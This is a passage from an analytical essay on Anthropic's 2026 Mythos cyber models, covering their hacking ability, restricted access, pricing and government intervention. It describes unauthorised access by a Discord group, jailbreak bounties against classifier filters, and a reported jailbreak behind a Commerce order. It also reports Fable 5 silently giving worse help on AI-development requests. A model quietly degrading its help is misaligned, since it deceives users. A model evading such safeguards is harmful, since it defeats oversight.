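The participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. Palo Alto Networks reported that advanced models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) in under three weeks, but its report covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Amazon Web Services found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. These companies know their own software better than outsiders do, but they were also Anthropic's partners and had received free use of the model.

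XBOW, a security company that had access to Mythos Preview, compared it with other models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a penetration testing background, XBOW called the model a major advance in finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites from the code alone. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses because it was so much cheaper.

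### Could small models do the same?

The most influential challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased, giving them only the relevant code. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take full control of some servers. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Mythos Preview's input price. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem and another got part of it, but one of the others declared the code robust.

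Finding a flaw in a few lines that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this and wrote that the experiments did not show that the models could find and exploit such flaws on their own. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also contained a hint about its location. Fort asked the models to describe how they would exploit the flaws but did not have them build working exploits.

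A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired version. Only one gave the right answer every time, and three were wrong every time. The original eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, at least for the models that reported a flaw whether or not there was one.

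The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. It gave larger models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that none of them correctly identified either flaw, and that they mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

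AISLE answered part of the objection in a follow-up, *System Over Model*. It built a program that used small models to search an entire codebase without anyone picking out the code first. The program found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, along with new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

Together these tests support Fort's view that the system around a model matters as much as the model, at least for the easier flaws. A company with skilled engineers can therefore find many of its own bugs without waiting for Anthropic's permission. The tests are less reassuring about attackers. Mythos Preview found these flaws after a one-paragraph request and a simple search through the files, and could then write the FreeBSD exploit itself. Someone who lacks AISLE's expertise gains far more from a model like that.

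Critics often quoted AISLE's results as if they showed much more than they did. Schneier cited them as the main evidence in a video that called Mythos "marketing hype". He apparently advises AISLE, according to the same essay. AISLE's business depends on customers believing they don't need one particular model, while Anthropic's benefits if they believe they do. These interests are a good reason to look at exactly what each company tested, though they don't make the results wrong.

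### A single flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and other devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the results. He described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

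The model listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The model also found about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as security problems, and Stenberg thought the explanations were very good. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found better or more advanced problems than the tools he already had.

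This is the strongest evidence against Anthropic on finding flaws, because Stenberg knows the code and had nothing to sell. But new flaws were unusually hard to find in curl, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. The model's report began with the caveat that new flaws in the most heavily used parts of curl were unlikely. Stenberg made a similar allowance and added that he could speak only about one program.

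The result shows that older AI tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl. The same is probably true of some other software. Firefox had not had the same months of AI scanning, apart from the work with Opus 4.6, so its 271 flaws may partly reflect how much was left to find. A fair comparison would run an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code, which AI had not already scanned, with the same budget, and count the flaws each found.

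### Which of the April statements held up

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. AISI's tests and ExploitBench both support this without relying on the company's word. Anthropic was also right that the model could find many serious flaws in software that experts had been testing for years. The evidence is that Mozilla's programmers had to fix them.

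Anthropic also went too far in calling the model a "step-change" in finding flaws. That may be true, but the surge in searching for flaws and the results from curl and AISLE leave too many other explanations. The Firefox comparison of 181 with 2 also made the model's range look wider than it was.

Anthropic also misjudged its lead. At the launch, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network, though it was still well behind at building exploits. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but it does not make the danger smaller, because if a competitor can nearly catch up in a month, defenders have less time than Anthropic told them.

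Other statements still rest on Anthropic's word. The "thousands" of serious zero-days were a projection from 198 checked reports. Anthropic gave no record of how often its untrained engineers had failed before one of them woke up to a working exploit. It promised to publish the reports behind its hashes within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about each flaw. Its contractors have to check each flaw before the maintainers are told, so flaws still waiting for that check have no publication deadline.

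No one can check what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April. Epoch AI thought companies would have had to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The increase might have been smaller than Anthropic feared, because AISI's networks had no defenders, most of Mozilla's bugs were only one step in a longer chain, and real criminals have to worry about getting caught. But the ability that worried Anthropic most was real, and Altman's hint that the company overstated the model's abilities is mostly wrong about exploits and only partly right about finding flaws.

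## Does the bomb shelter comparison fit?

Altman's joke has four parts: a company has built a bomb, the company is about to drop it, a shelter costs $100 million, and only customers the company chooses may buy one. The first part is accurate enough for a joke, since Mythos Preview could write exploits that earlier models could not. The price, which is the easiest part to check, is wrong.

### The $100 million

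The $100 million in Anthropic's launch was the value of its free usage credits, which Anthropic said would cover "substantial usage" during the model's research preview. In April, then, Anthropic was paying for customers' initial use of the model, and Platformer had reported this two weeks before the podcast.

Altman may have had the credits in mind and presented a gift as a price, or he may have just picked a large round number. He didn't explain the figure in the published quotations, and Core Memory's page for the episode has no explanation either. Any link between the two figures is an inference unless he confirms it.

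At list price, the $100 million in credits Anthropic was giving away would buy about 2.2 trillion tokens, assuming the model reads four tokens for every one it writes. Input tokens cost $25 per million and output tokens $125 per million, so that mix averages $45 per million. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the credits would cover about 22,000 attempts at AISI's simulated company network. A single customer would have to use that much before its bill reached $100 million, the price of Altman's shelter.

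Anthropic later said the project had roughly 50 initial partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). If they had split the credits evenly, each would have received about $2 million, or 44 billion tokens at the same mix. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so $2 million would pay for at least a hundred searches of that size. The even split is only an illustration, since a company like Amazon has far more code to check than a small open-source project, and Anthropic said the credits would also cover "additional participants".

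### What participants pay after the credits

Anthropic still stood to make money from Glasswing. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay the list price, five times that of Opus 4.6. Companies often offer free use at first to win customers, and an organisation that had spent months building Mythos Preview into its security work would have good reason to keep paying.

Anthropic's commercial interest was easier to see in June, when it announced the expansion of Glasswing. It warned that cyberattacks could become much more frequent once many companies had models as capable as Mythos. In the same announcement, it promoted Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools available. That may well be true, but those organisations would also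 be a very large market for Anthropic. The announcement fits Altman's comparison better than the $100 million does.

Anthropic's prices since then don't look like those of a seller exploiting a panic. When it released Mythos 5 to approved customers in June, it charged 60% less than it had for Mythos Preview, or $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Fable 5, the safeguarded version that anyone could buy, cost the same. In November Anthropic cut the prices of both lines to $8 and $40, according to the cloud-cost company CloudZero. That made the restricted model 68% cheaper per token than Mythos Preview had been in April.

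Competition is a likely reason for the November price cut, which left Fable 5.2 cheaper than one of OpenAI's leading models. A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost roughly twice as much per task as the version before it, according to independent testing that CloudZero cited.

Anthropic also kept giving some of its product away. In August it set aside another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

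### Who the shelter protects

A shelter protects only the people inside, but a software patch can protect everyone who installs it. When Apple or Microsoft patches its operating system, the fix reaches people who have never heard of Mythos or paid Anthropic anything. Anthropic estimated in June that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible for firms whose software runs on so many machines.

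The word "shelter" fits better for organisations with a lot of private software. If a bank wrote its own payment system, for example, nobody outside the bank can repair that code. So if Anthropic doesn't select the bank, the bank has to look for flaws with weaker tools while its selected competitors use Mythos Preview. It would still benefit from other people's patches to Windows or Linux, but those patches wouldn't fix its own code.

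### Threats and warnings

The most serious part of the joke is that the seller is about to drop the bomb himself, so he is threatening his customers to make them pay. If someone else were about to bomb them, he would only be warning them, even if he made a good living selling shelters.

The philosopher Robert Nozick examined this difference in his 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slightly simplified version, his account of coercion has six conditions. The speaker wants to stop the listener from doing something and tells the listener that, if they do it anyway, the speaker will bring about a consequence that makes it a worse choice than holding back. The listener finds this credible and holds back, partly to make that consequence less likely.

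To threaten a bank in Nozick's sense, Anthropic would have to tell it that turning down Mythos Preview would lead Anthropic to cause an attack. Anthropic had the means to do so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that releasing the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", and that in theory Anthropic could have used the exploits itself. But having the means to hurt someone is not a threat. Anthropic said it would keep the model from the public, and it didn't make that depend on whether anybody signed up.

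Refusing to take part brought no extra punishment, though a critic could argue that the threat was implicit. Anthropic said that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, so companies knew that it would one day help to spread the ability. In a way, they were being told to repair their software before then. But Anthropic made wider release depend on better safeguards, and a bank that refused to take part would face the same release, on the same day and with the same safeguards, as a bank that spent millions on Mythos Preview.

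Nozick also needed a way to tell threats from offers, because both take the form "do this, or else". A robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life". The difference is how refusing compares with the baseline, which is what would normally happen to the listener without the proposal. The robber's victim would normally walk home unharmed, so the robber makes refusing worse than the baseline. The patient is already ill, so refusing the company's proposal leaves them no worse off than if it had never been made. On this test, access to Mythos Preview was an offer, because a bank that turned it down was in the same position as if Anthropic had never called.

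Wanting to influence people doesn't turn a warning into a threat either. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay of the same name, gives cases in which an employer tells workers that the business will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to frighten the workers, but a warning if the employer would close anyway and says so purely to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who really would close, but says so hoping to change the vote.

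Anthropic's launch resembles the disputed case, since the company plainly wanted organisations to act on what it told them. But Nozick's distinction depends on why the speaker chose to bring about the harm. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail wants to change his behaviour, but she would fail him for bad work anyway. Anthropic would be on the wrong side of this distinction only if it had built Mythos partly to make life more dangerous for companies that didn't buy it. There is no evidence that it did. The hacking ability came with general improvements that made the model more useful for many other kinds of work.

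### "This is not a special model"

A warning also has to be about a danger that is coming anyway, and Anthropic made a prediction about this that people could check. On 13 April, six days after the launch, its co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the Semafor World Economy conference in Washington. "This is not a special model," he said, as quoted in Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) and the Associated Press story by Boak and O'Brien. He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months and, a year to a year and a half after that, Chinese models with the same abilities to be available for anyone to download.

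Clark said this eight days before the podcast came out, so he wasn't answering Altman. It was also an odd sales pitch for a product that cost five times as much as the previous one, because a customer who believed him could wait a few months and buy from somebody else. But "get ready before the others arrive" can also sell a security product very well, because a short deadline is a good reason to act at once. The remark therefore counts against the idea that Anthropic was presenting itself as the only possible protector, but it doesn't rule out a sales motive.

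GPT-5.5 largely confirmed the first half of Clark's prediction within weeks, although it was weaker at writing exploits. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. On this evidence, most of the danger Anthropic described did not depend on what it did with its own model.

### Building the danger and selling the remedy

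The best reply is that, whether or not Anthropic is threatening anyone, it profits from a danger it helped create. The pharmaceutical company would be in a similar position if its own laboratory had bred the disease and kept every sample locked up, while rival laboratories were close to breeding the same thing. It still wouldn't be robbing anyone by selling the cure, but most people would feel differently about the price and would want to know why it bred the disease.

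Clark's own account strengthens this reply. According to Washington Technology, he said that work with earlier models had led Anthropic to expect hacking ability to be "sort of inherent" in the next really big model it trained. The ability was a by-product, but Anthropic expected it when it went ahead with training.

The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that some offers are coercive for a related reason. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers a starving person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than starving. But if the person is stuck there only because the employer stops anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life the person could have had after leaving, which makes the offer coercive.

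Companies could protect themselves without Anthropic by using OpenAI's models, the cheaper systems that AISLE tested, or human experts. Anthropic also didn't write the flaws in their software, some of which were decades older than Mythos. But it made those flaws much cheaper to find and exploit, in a market where each developer's progress pushes the others to go faster. That competition also weakens the defense that others would have built the same thing anyway, because every leading AI company can say this about its rivals. If the excuse works for each of them, nobody is responsible for a danger they all helped to create.

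Some critics would go further and say that no company should build such a model. They would compare the bank's position with a world without Mythos and conclude that the bank is worse off than it ought to be. This is a serious objection to building the model, but it doesn't make the sale a threat, because the bank suffers the same loss whether it buys or refuses.

Philosophers usually call it exploitation when a seller uses a strong bargaining position to keep most of the gains from a deal. Anthropic was in a strong position in April, when nobody else had a model as good at writing exploits. But it handed out free credits and later cut its prices, so the terms of the deal give little support to a charge of exploitation. The complaint that Anthropic earns money from a problem it knowingly made worse is much harder to dismiss, and it is the fairest part of Altman's joke, which also includes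 a false price and a threat.

### Only if the seller picks you

Altman was right that customers couldn't simply buy Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the participants, and those it added in June had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic restricted access to the model's successors in a similar way. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, while the public could buy Fable 5.1.

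Since October, security professionals with any paid Claude plan, including an individual Pro subscription, have been able to apply for one of three levels of access that include Mythos models, according to Anthropic's page on its *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, so that part of Altman's joke remains true, but applicants no longer have to run a large part of the world's software.

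It is also the part that fits worst with the rest of the joke. If the model is anything like a bomb, a responsible seller has to choose its customers carefully, because selling the model without safeguards to everyone who can pay is the closest Anthropic could come to dropping the bomb.

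## Who was given access, and who decided

In April Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. By the end of the month the White House was objecting to giving more users access, and in June a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Altman's complaint about a small group therefore applies to decisions by both Anthropic and the government.

### How Anthropic chose

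Most of what is known about Anthropic's criteria comes from the June expansion. Anthropic said then that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The expansion added partners in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered poorly. Many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on.

Most of the eleven launch partners make important software, which explains their selection better than favouritism does. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, and Linux runs most servers. Three partners, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, had recently made deals to provide Anthropic with more computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. But Google also sells AI models that compete with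 Claude, so Anthropic wasn't just rewarding its suppliers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders can't run the same check on the June group. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, because hackers could use a public list to find a way to the model. But without the names, outsiders also can't tell whether a good customer got access ahead of a more important hospital network.

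There was no regular way to apply for Mythos Preview. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and in June the company was still working on a formal programme for deciding who qualified. Lobbying favours large companies because they have staff to do it.

### Who missed out

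The first 50 or so partners were mostly American, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). After Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs in April, several of the largest US banks began testing Mythos Preview at the officials' urging. European banks had no access, and the French company Mistral AI started developing its own model in response. Even so, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

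The June expansion gave access to organisations in more than 15 countries. The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, India, Japan and South Korea, according to the Financial Times, as cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. All the countries listed were friendly to the United States. The organisations' names are private, so it's unclear whether any of the European banks were given access.

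China did not get access. The New York Times reported in May that a member of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for it at a conference in Singapore and been refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request, while the Chinese embassy in Washington said it knew nothing about it and denied any government link. Refusing was the obvious decision if Anthropic was right about what the model could do. But Chinese hospitals and power stations also run on flawed software, and Glasswing can help them only through patches to products that are also used in other countries.

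Small firms and most open-source maintainers also didn't get access. Even Daniel Stenberg of curl, who was offered access, received only a report. For many maintainers, keeping up with bug reports was a bigger problem than lack of access, and a tool that writes more reports would not help with that. The Linux Foundation said they were already struggling with AI-generated bug reports and a growing pile of proposed code changes, according to TechInformed.

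### The Discord group

On 21 April, the day Altman's interview came out, Bloomberg reported that a few people had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. The group guessed where the model was located online from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Fortune (2026) relayed these details from Bloomberg's report and added that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the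 contractor's environment.

This was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose safety plan depended on controlling who used the model. The group, which gave a journalist a demonstration, had a version without the filters Anthropic later built for the public. If curious hobbyists could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have managed it too, and would have kept its access secret.

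Restricting access still keeps the model from nearly every criminal, but the breach shows why giving more organisations access adds risk. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. The real probabilities are unknown, and this leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a shorter list of partners wouldn't have prevented it.

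### The White House and 70 more companies

In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic announced no expansion until June, when it said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand.

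The administration was concerned about security, but also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to add users without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that agencies including the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, already had access.

This episode counts against Altman's claim about control, in which Anthropic was using fear to limit access. About nine days after Altman described people who wanted to keep AI in a smaller group, the press reported that Anthropic had tried to more than double the group with access to Mythos and that the government had objected. Anthropic had a commercial reason to add customers, so the attempt doesn't prove generosity.

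### Fable 5 and its filters

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing's partners, but it has filters called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with distillation, which means using one model's answers in bulk to train another. Anthropic said the switch to Opus 4.8 affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though the share would be far higher for a security researcher.

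In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but those tests included no attempt to evade them. The company tested evasion separately by offering outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic hoped to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them, though it did not expect to prevent them completely. It began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to help catch those people.

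A week earlier, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic had written that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards good enough for a general release. The company is unlikely to have finished them in seven days, and more likely stopped waiting for precise filters. On 2 June it had wanted filters that were both strong and precise, but it admitted that the ones it released on 9 June were too broad. The choice was defensible, since an overcautious filter mostly inconveniences users, but the earlier statement gave readers a misleading idea of how close the release was.

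Fable 5 also had a filter that users could not see. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to notify users whenever the model handed over a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. A researcher building a rival system could have received worse help without knowing why.

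AI researchers objected at once. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic was worried about AI speeding up AI development, it should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use the model. By 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic had agreed to make these downgrades visible too. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

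But the downgrades continued. Anthropic said its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with American chips and software. This filter fits Altman's accusation about control better than anything else Anthropic did in 2026. Unlike the hacking filters, which keep a weapon from criminals, it also keeps a very useful tool from Anthropic's competitors.

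### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly establish every user's nationality. Vetted defenders therefore lost access to Mythos 5 too.

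The government did not publish the order. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reports that Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

Anthropic believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If this account is right, the government withdrew a product over something that programmers do every day. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and the government has not published its evidence.

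The order is also hard to explain on security grounds alone. Later in June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that OpenAI offered its model to partners in several foreign countries and met no similar restriction. Axios also mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. However, Anthropic had also released a filtered version of its model to the general public, so a jailbreak could have been used by many more people.

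Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and access to both models started to return the next day.

Altman's fourth claim was about who should control AI, and Anthropic's position on that was mixed. It complied with the order but said a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A company that wanted sole control of the technology would be unlikely to ask for that, though a large company can usually handle regulation more easily than a small competitor. Anthropic had also spent the spring warning officials about its own models, which can't have helped it persuade them in June that they were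 overreacting.

### Was computing power the real reason?

Some observers never believed that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of hackers. In *The Compute Confession*, published on launch day, the investment writer Ben Pouladian (2026) argued that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run and had presented withholding it as a safety measure. He based this on the model's high price and cited no inside information in the public part of the article.

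Better evidence came from Anthropic, which said in the leaked draft from March that Mythos would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", as The Information reported. Anthropic was already short of servers, and its products were becoming less reliable as demand grew. The Financial Times later published industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and 5 trillion for Fable 5. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with more of them generally costs more to run. If those estimates are right and the larger one refers to Mythos Preview, then Fable 5, the model the public eventually got, was over a third smaller than the one Anthropic had held back.

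Anthropic denied that a shortage of compute was limiting access. After the White House objected to the 70 extra companies, a spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The statement was about those companies, though, and Anthropic could easily have had enough capacity to serve 120 organisations but not hundreds of millions of people.

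Computing capacity was still tight in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, planned to charge extra after that, and said it would return the model to the plans when it had enough capacity. It later extended the free period, and on 20 July it made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive plans. Anthropic thus dealt with the shortage by charging for use, without needing to ask what customers wanted the model for.

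The shortage also can't explain why Mythos 5 remained restricted when anyone could pay for Fable 5 from the first day. The two are the same underlying model at the same price, so there is no obvious reason why one would strain Anthropic's servers more than the other, and the important difference between them is the filters.

A shortage of computing power was therefore probably an obstacle to a public release in April, and Anthropic should have said so in its announcement, as it had in the draft. But the evidence that the shortage was the main reason for limiting access is weak. The same draft contained the warning about hackers, and the restriction on unfiltered models was still in place several months after the best evidence of a shortage.

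### Access by December

Anthropic next let more organisations benefit from the model without using it directly. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, which was then in public testing for Enterprise customers (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*). A customer gets a list of flaws in its own code but can't ask the model to attack somebody else's. For a bank with private software, this removes much of the disadvantage of being outside Glasswing, if it is willing to become a paying customer.

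Professional security testers need more than Anthropic's public models allow. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that these models block most security work, including legitimate work. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the programme, which reduces the blocking for professionals who pass its checks. By November the restricted model was Mythos 5.2, which was still available only to vetted users.

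Two days later, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses the company's strongest models to regularly check the code of open-source projects that sign up. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software over six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. The scanner is mainly meant to avoid this wait by sending projects their reports immediately, without a human check.

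Maintainers who use the service get reports sooner but have to find the false alarms themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and usually turns away new ones. So the maintainers with the least time, and the projects with the fewest users, still get the least help. They may receive human-checked reports, which Anthropic also sends to projects that never signed up. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 projects by 2 November, but knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws.

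### A head start for whom?

The case for restricting Mythos Preview is that defenders needed time. If Anthropic had given everyone the unfiltered model in April, attackers could have begun searching the same code as defenders on the same day. Glasswing launched 63 days before Fable 5 was released, and its first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first two months. Fable 5's filters then extended the defenders' head start, because the public could use the model for almost everything except hacking.

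But giving large software makers a head start can increase the danger for their slower customers, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. A bank with a large security team may install a patch the night it comes out, while a small clinic may take months and remain exposed to attackers who may have learned of the flaw from the patch. The clinic is better off in the long run, since the flaw was always there, but it needs help installing patches far more than it needs Mythos.

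In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, even though partners had found many vulnerabilities. It had already said in June that the hard part was now checking, reporting and patching flaws. This weakens one complaint about exclusion, because giving thousands more people the model to find bugs in the same public software would mostly have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be handled. The complaint is stronger for firms with private code, which had to wait until August to scan it with Mythos 5 through Claude Security.

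Anthropic's power over access is a concern even if it chose well. For months a private company decided which banks, hospitals and security firms could use the best available tool, and its choices affected competition between them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the start, while smaller rivals did not. The government did little to fix this when it got involved, since it negotiated in private and then issued an order it didn't publish.

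Anthropic could have restricted access with less secrecy. For OSS Scanner, it published the factors it considers, such as how many other projects depend on the code and whether attackers can reach it remotely. Publishing a similar list for Glasswing in April would not have given any hackers access to the model.

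## OpenAI's own warnings and restricted releases

Altman had been warning people about AI for more than a decade when he mocked Anthropic for frightening its customers. OpenAI was also restricting access to its most permissive security model before the podcast came out. Altman never said that every model should be available to everyone, so whether this makes him a hypocrite depends on what he objected to in April.

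### Altman's warnings from 2015 to 2023

In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". He wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but less likely to kill every human. He told readers who were already afraid that they could skip to the second part, about what to do.

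That is a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat to move people towards a recommended action. Altman had no AI model to sell at the time, so it wasn't marketing for one. But he then helped start a company to build what he had told people to fear, so he resembles the bomb-maker in his own joke.

Altman kept issuing warnings after OpenAI had a product. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) reported that he considered AI's future a toss-up. That May, he and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both men were running companies that sold AI models when they signed. Altman's August 2026 complaint that the AI industry dwells on extinction also applies to his own past statements.

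### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-2, over safety concerns seven years before Anthropic did the same. GPT-2 had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version instead, then larger ones over the next nine months.

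Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. Another, Miles Brundage, objected to Dresser's memo in 2026. Altman was not an author, but he became chief executive the month after the announcement and was in charge for most of the staged release.

Clark also worked on the report OpenAI published that August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019). It explained that releasing bigger versions one at a time gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each before the next came out. OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. But *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups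 that had replicated the full model.

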